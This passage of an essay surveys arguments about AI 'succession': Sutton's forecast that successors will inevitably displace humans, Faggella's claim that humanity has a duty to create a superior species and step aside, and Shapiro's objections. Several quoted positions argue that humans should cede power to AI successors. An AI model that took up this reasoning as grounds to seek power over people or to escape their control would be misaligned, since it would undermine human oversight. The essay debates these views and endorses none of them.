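Few people defend Sutton's argument about succession by name, but some share its conclusion or go beyond it. Teslo cites Ginevra Lily Davis's essay "The Silicon Man", which calls humans "an intermediary step" whose purpose may have been to create their successors. Kulveit quotes the AI entrepreneurs Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who argue that the only real choice is whether to hasten the technological revolution or wait for others to start it. They agree with Sutton that nobody can stop it, but in the quoted passage they don't say who will end up in power.

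Faggella asks more of people than Sutton, who advises them not to resist. According to Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Faggella argues that humans have a moral duty to bring about a superior species and then step aside. But unlike Sutton, who hasn't offered a test for a worthy successor, Faggella tries to describe one, and a person who accepts his test has grounds for rejecting a successor that fails it.

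David Shapiro used to believe in succession. He still accepts that machines will surpass humans in every way that matters, because people always want something better than what they have and no law of physics puts humans at the top, but he no longer thinks that replacement follows from this. He argues that Faggella's conclusion requires humanity to be inferior, unworthy and irredeemable, and he asks who has the authority to say so.

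That reply works less well against Sutton, who doesn't share the contempt for humanity that Shapiro finds in Faggella. Sutton expects our successors to be more intelligent than we are, but he told Patel that humanity may be the best thing there has been so far. If people are going to lose power anyway, his argument doesn't depend on whether they deserve to keep it.

Shapiro also has two arguments against the forecast. One is that people might use superintelligence to perfect the human body and live on as something "hyper-human" that still prefers the human form. Sutton could agree, since he counts augmented humans among the successors. The people Shapiro imagines could fulfil Sutton's forecast without machines replacing anyone.

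Shapiro's other argument is that there is no profit in replacing humanity, because everyone wants to go on existing, and so "No AI God will get investors." Sutton had already answered this in 2015, when he said that each step toward human-level AI would be profitable in itself. An investor who pays for a better warehouse robot this year and a better AI accountant the next can help fund humanity's replacement without wanting to or noticing.
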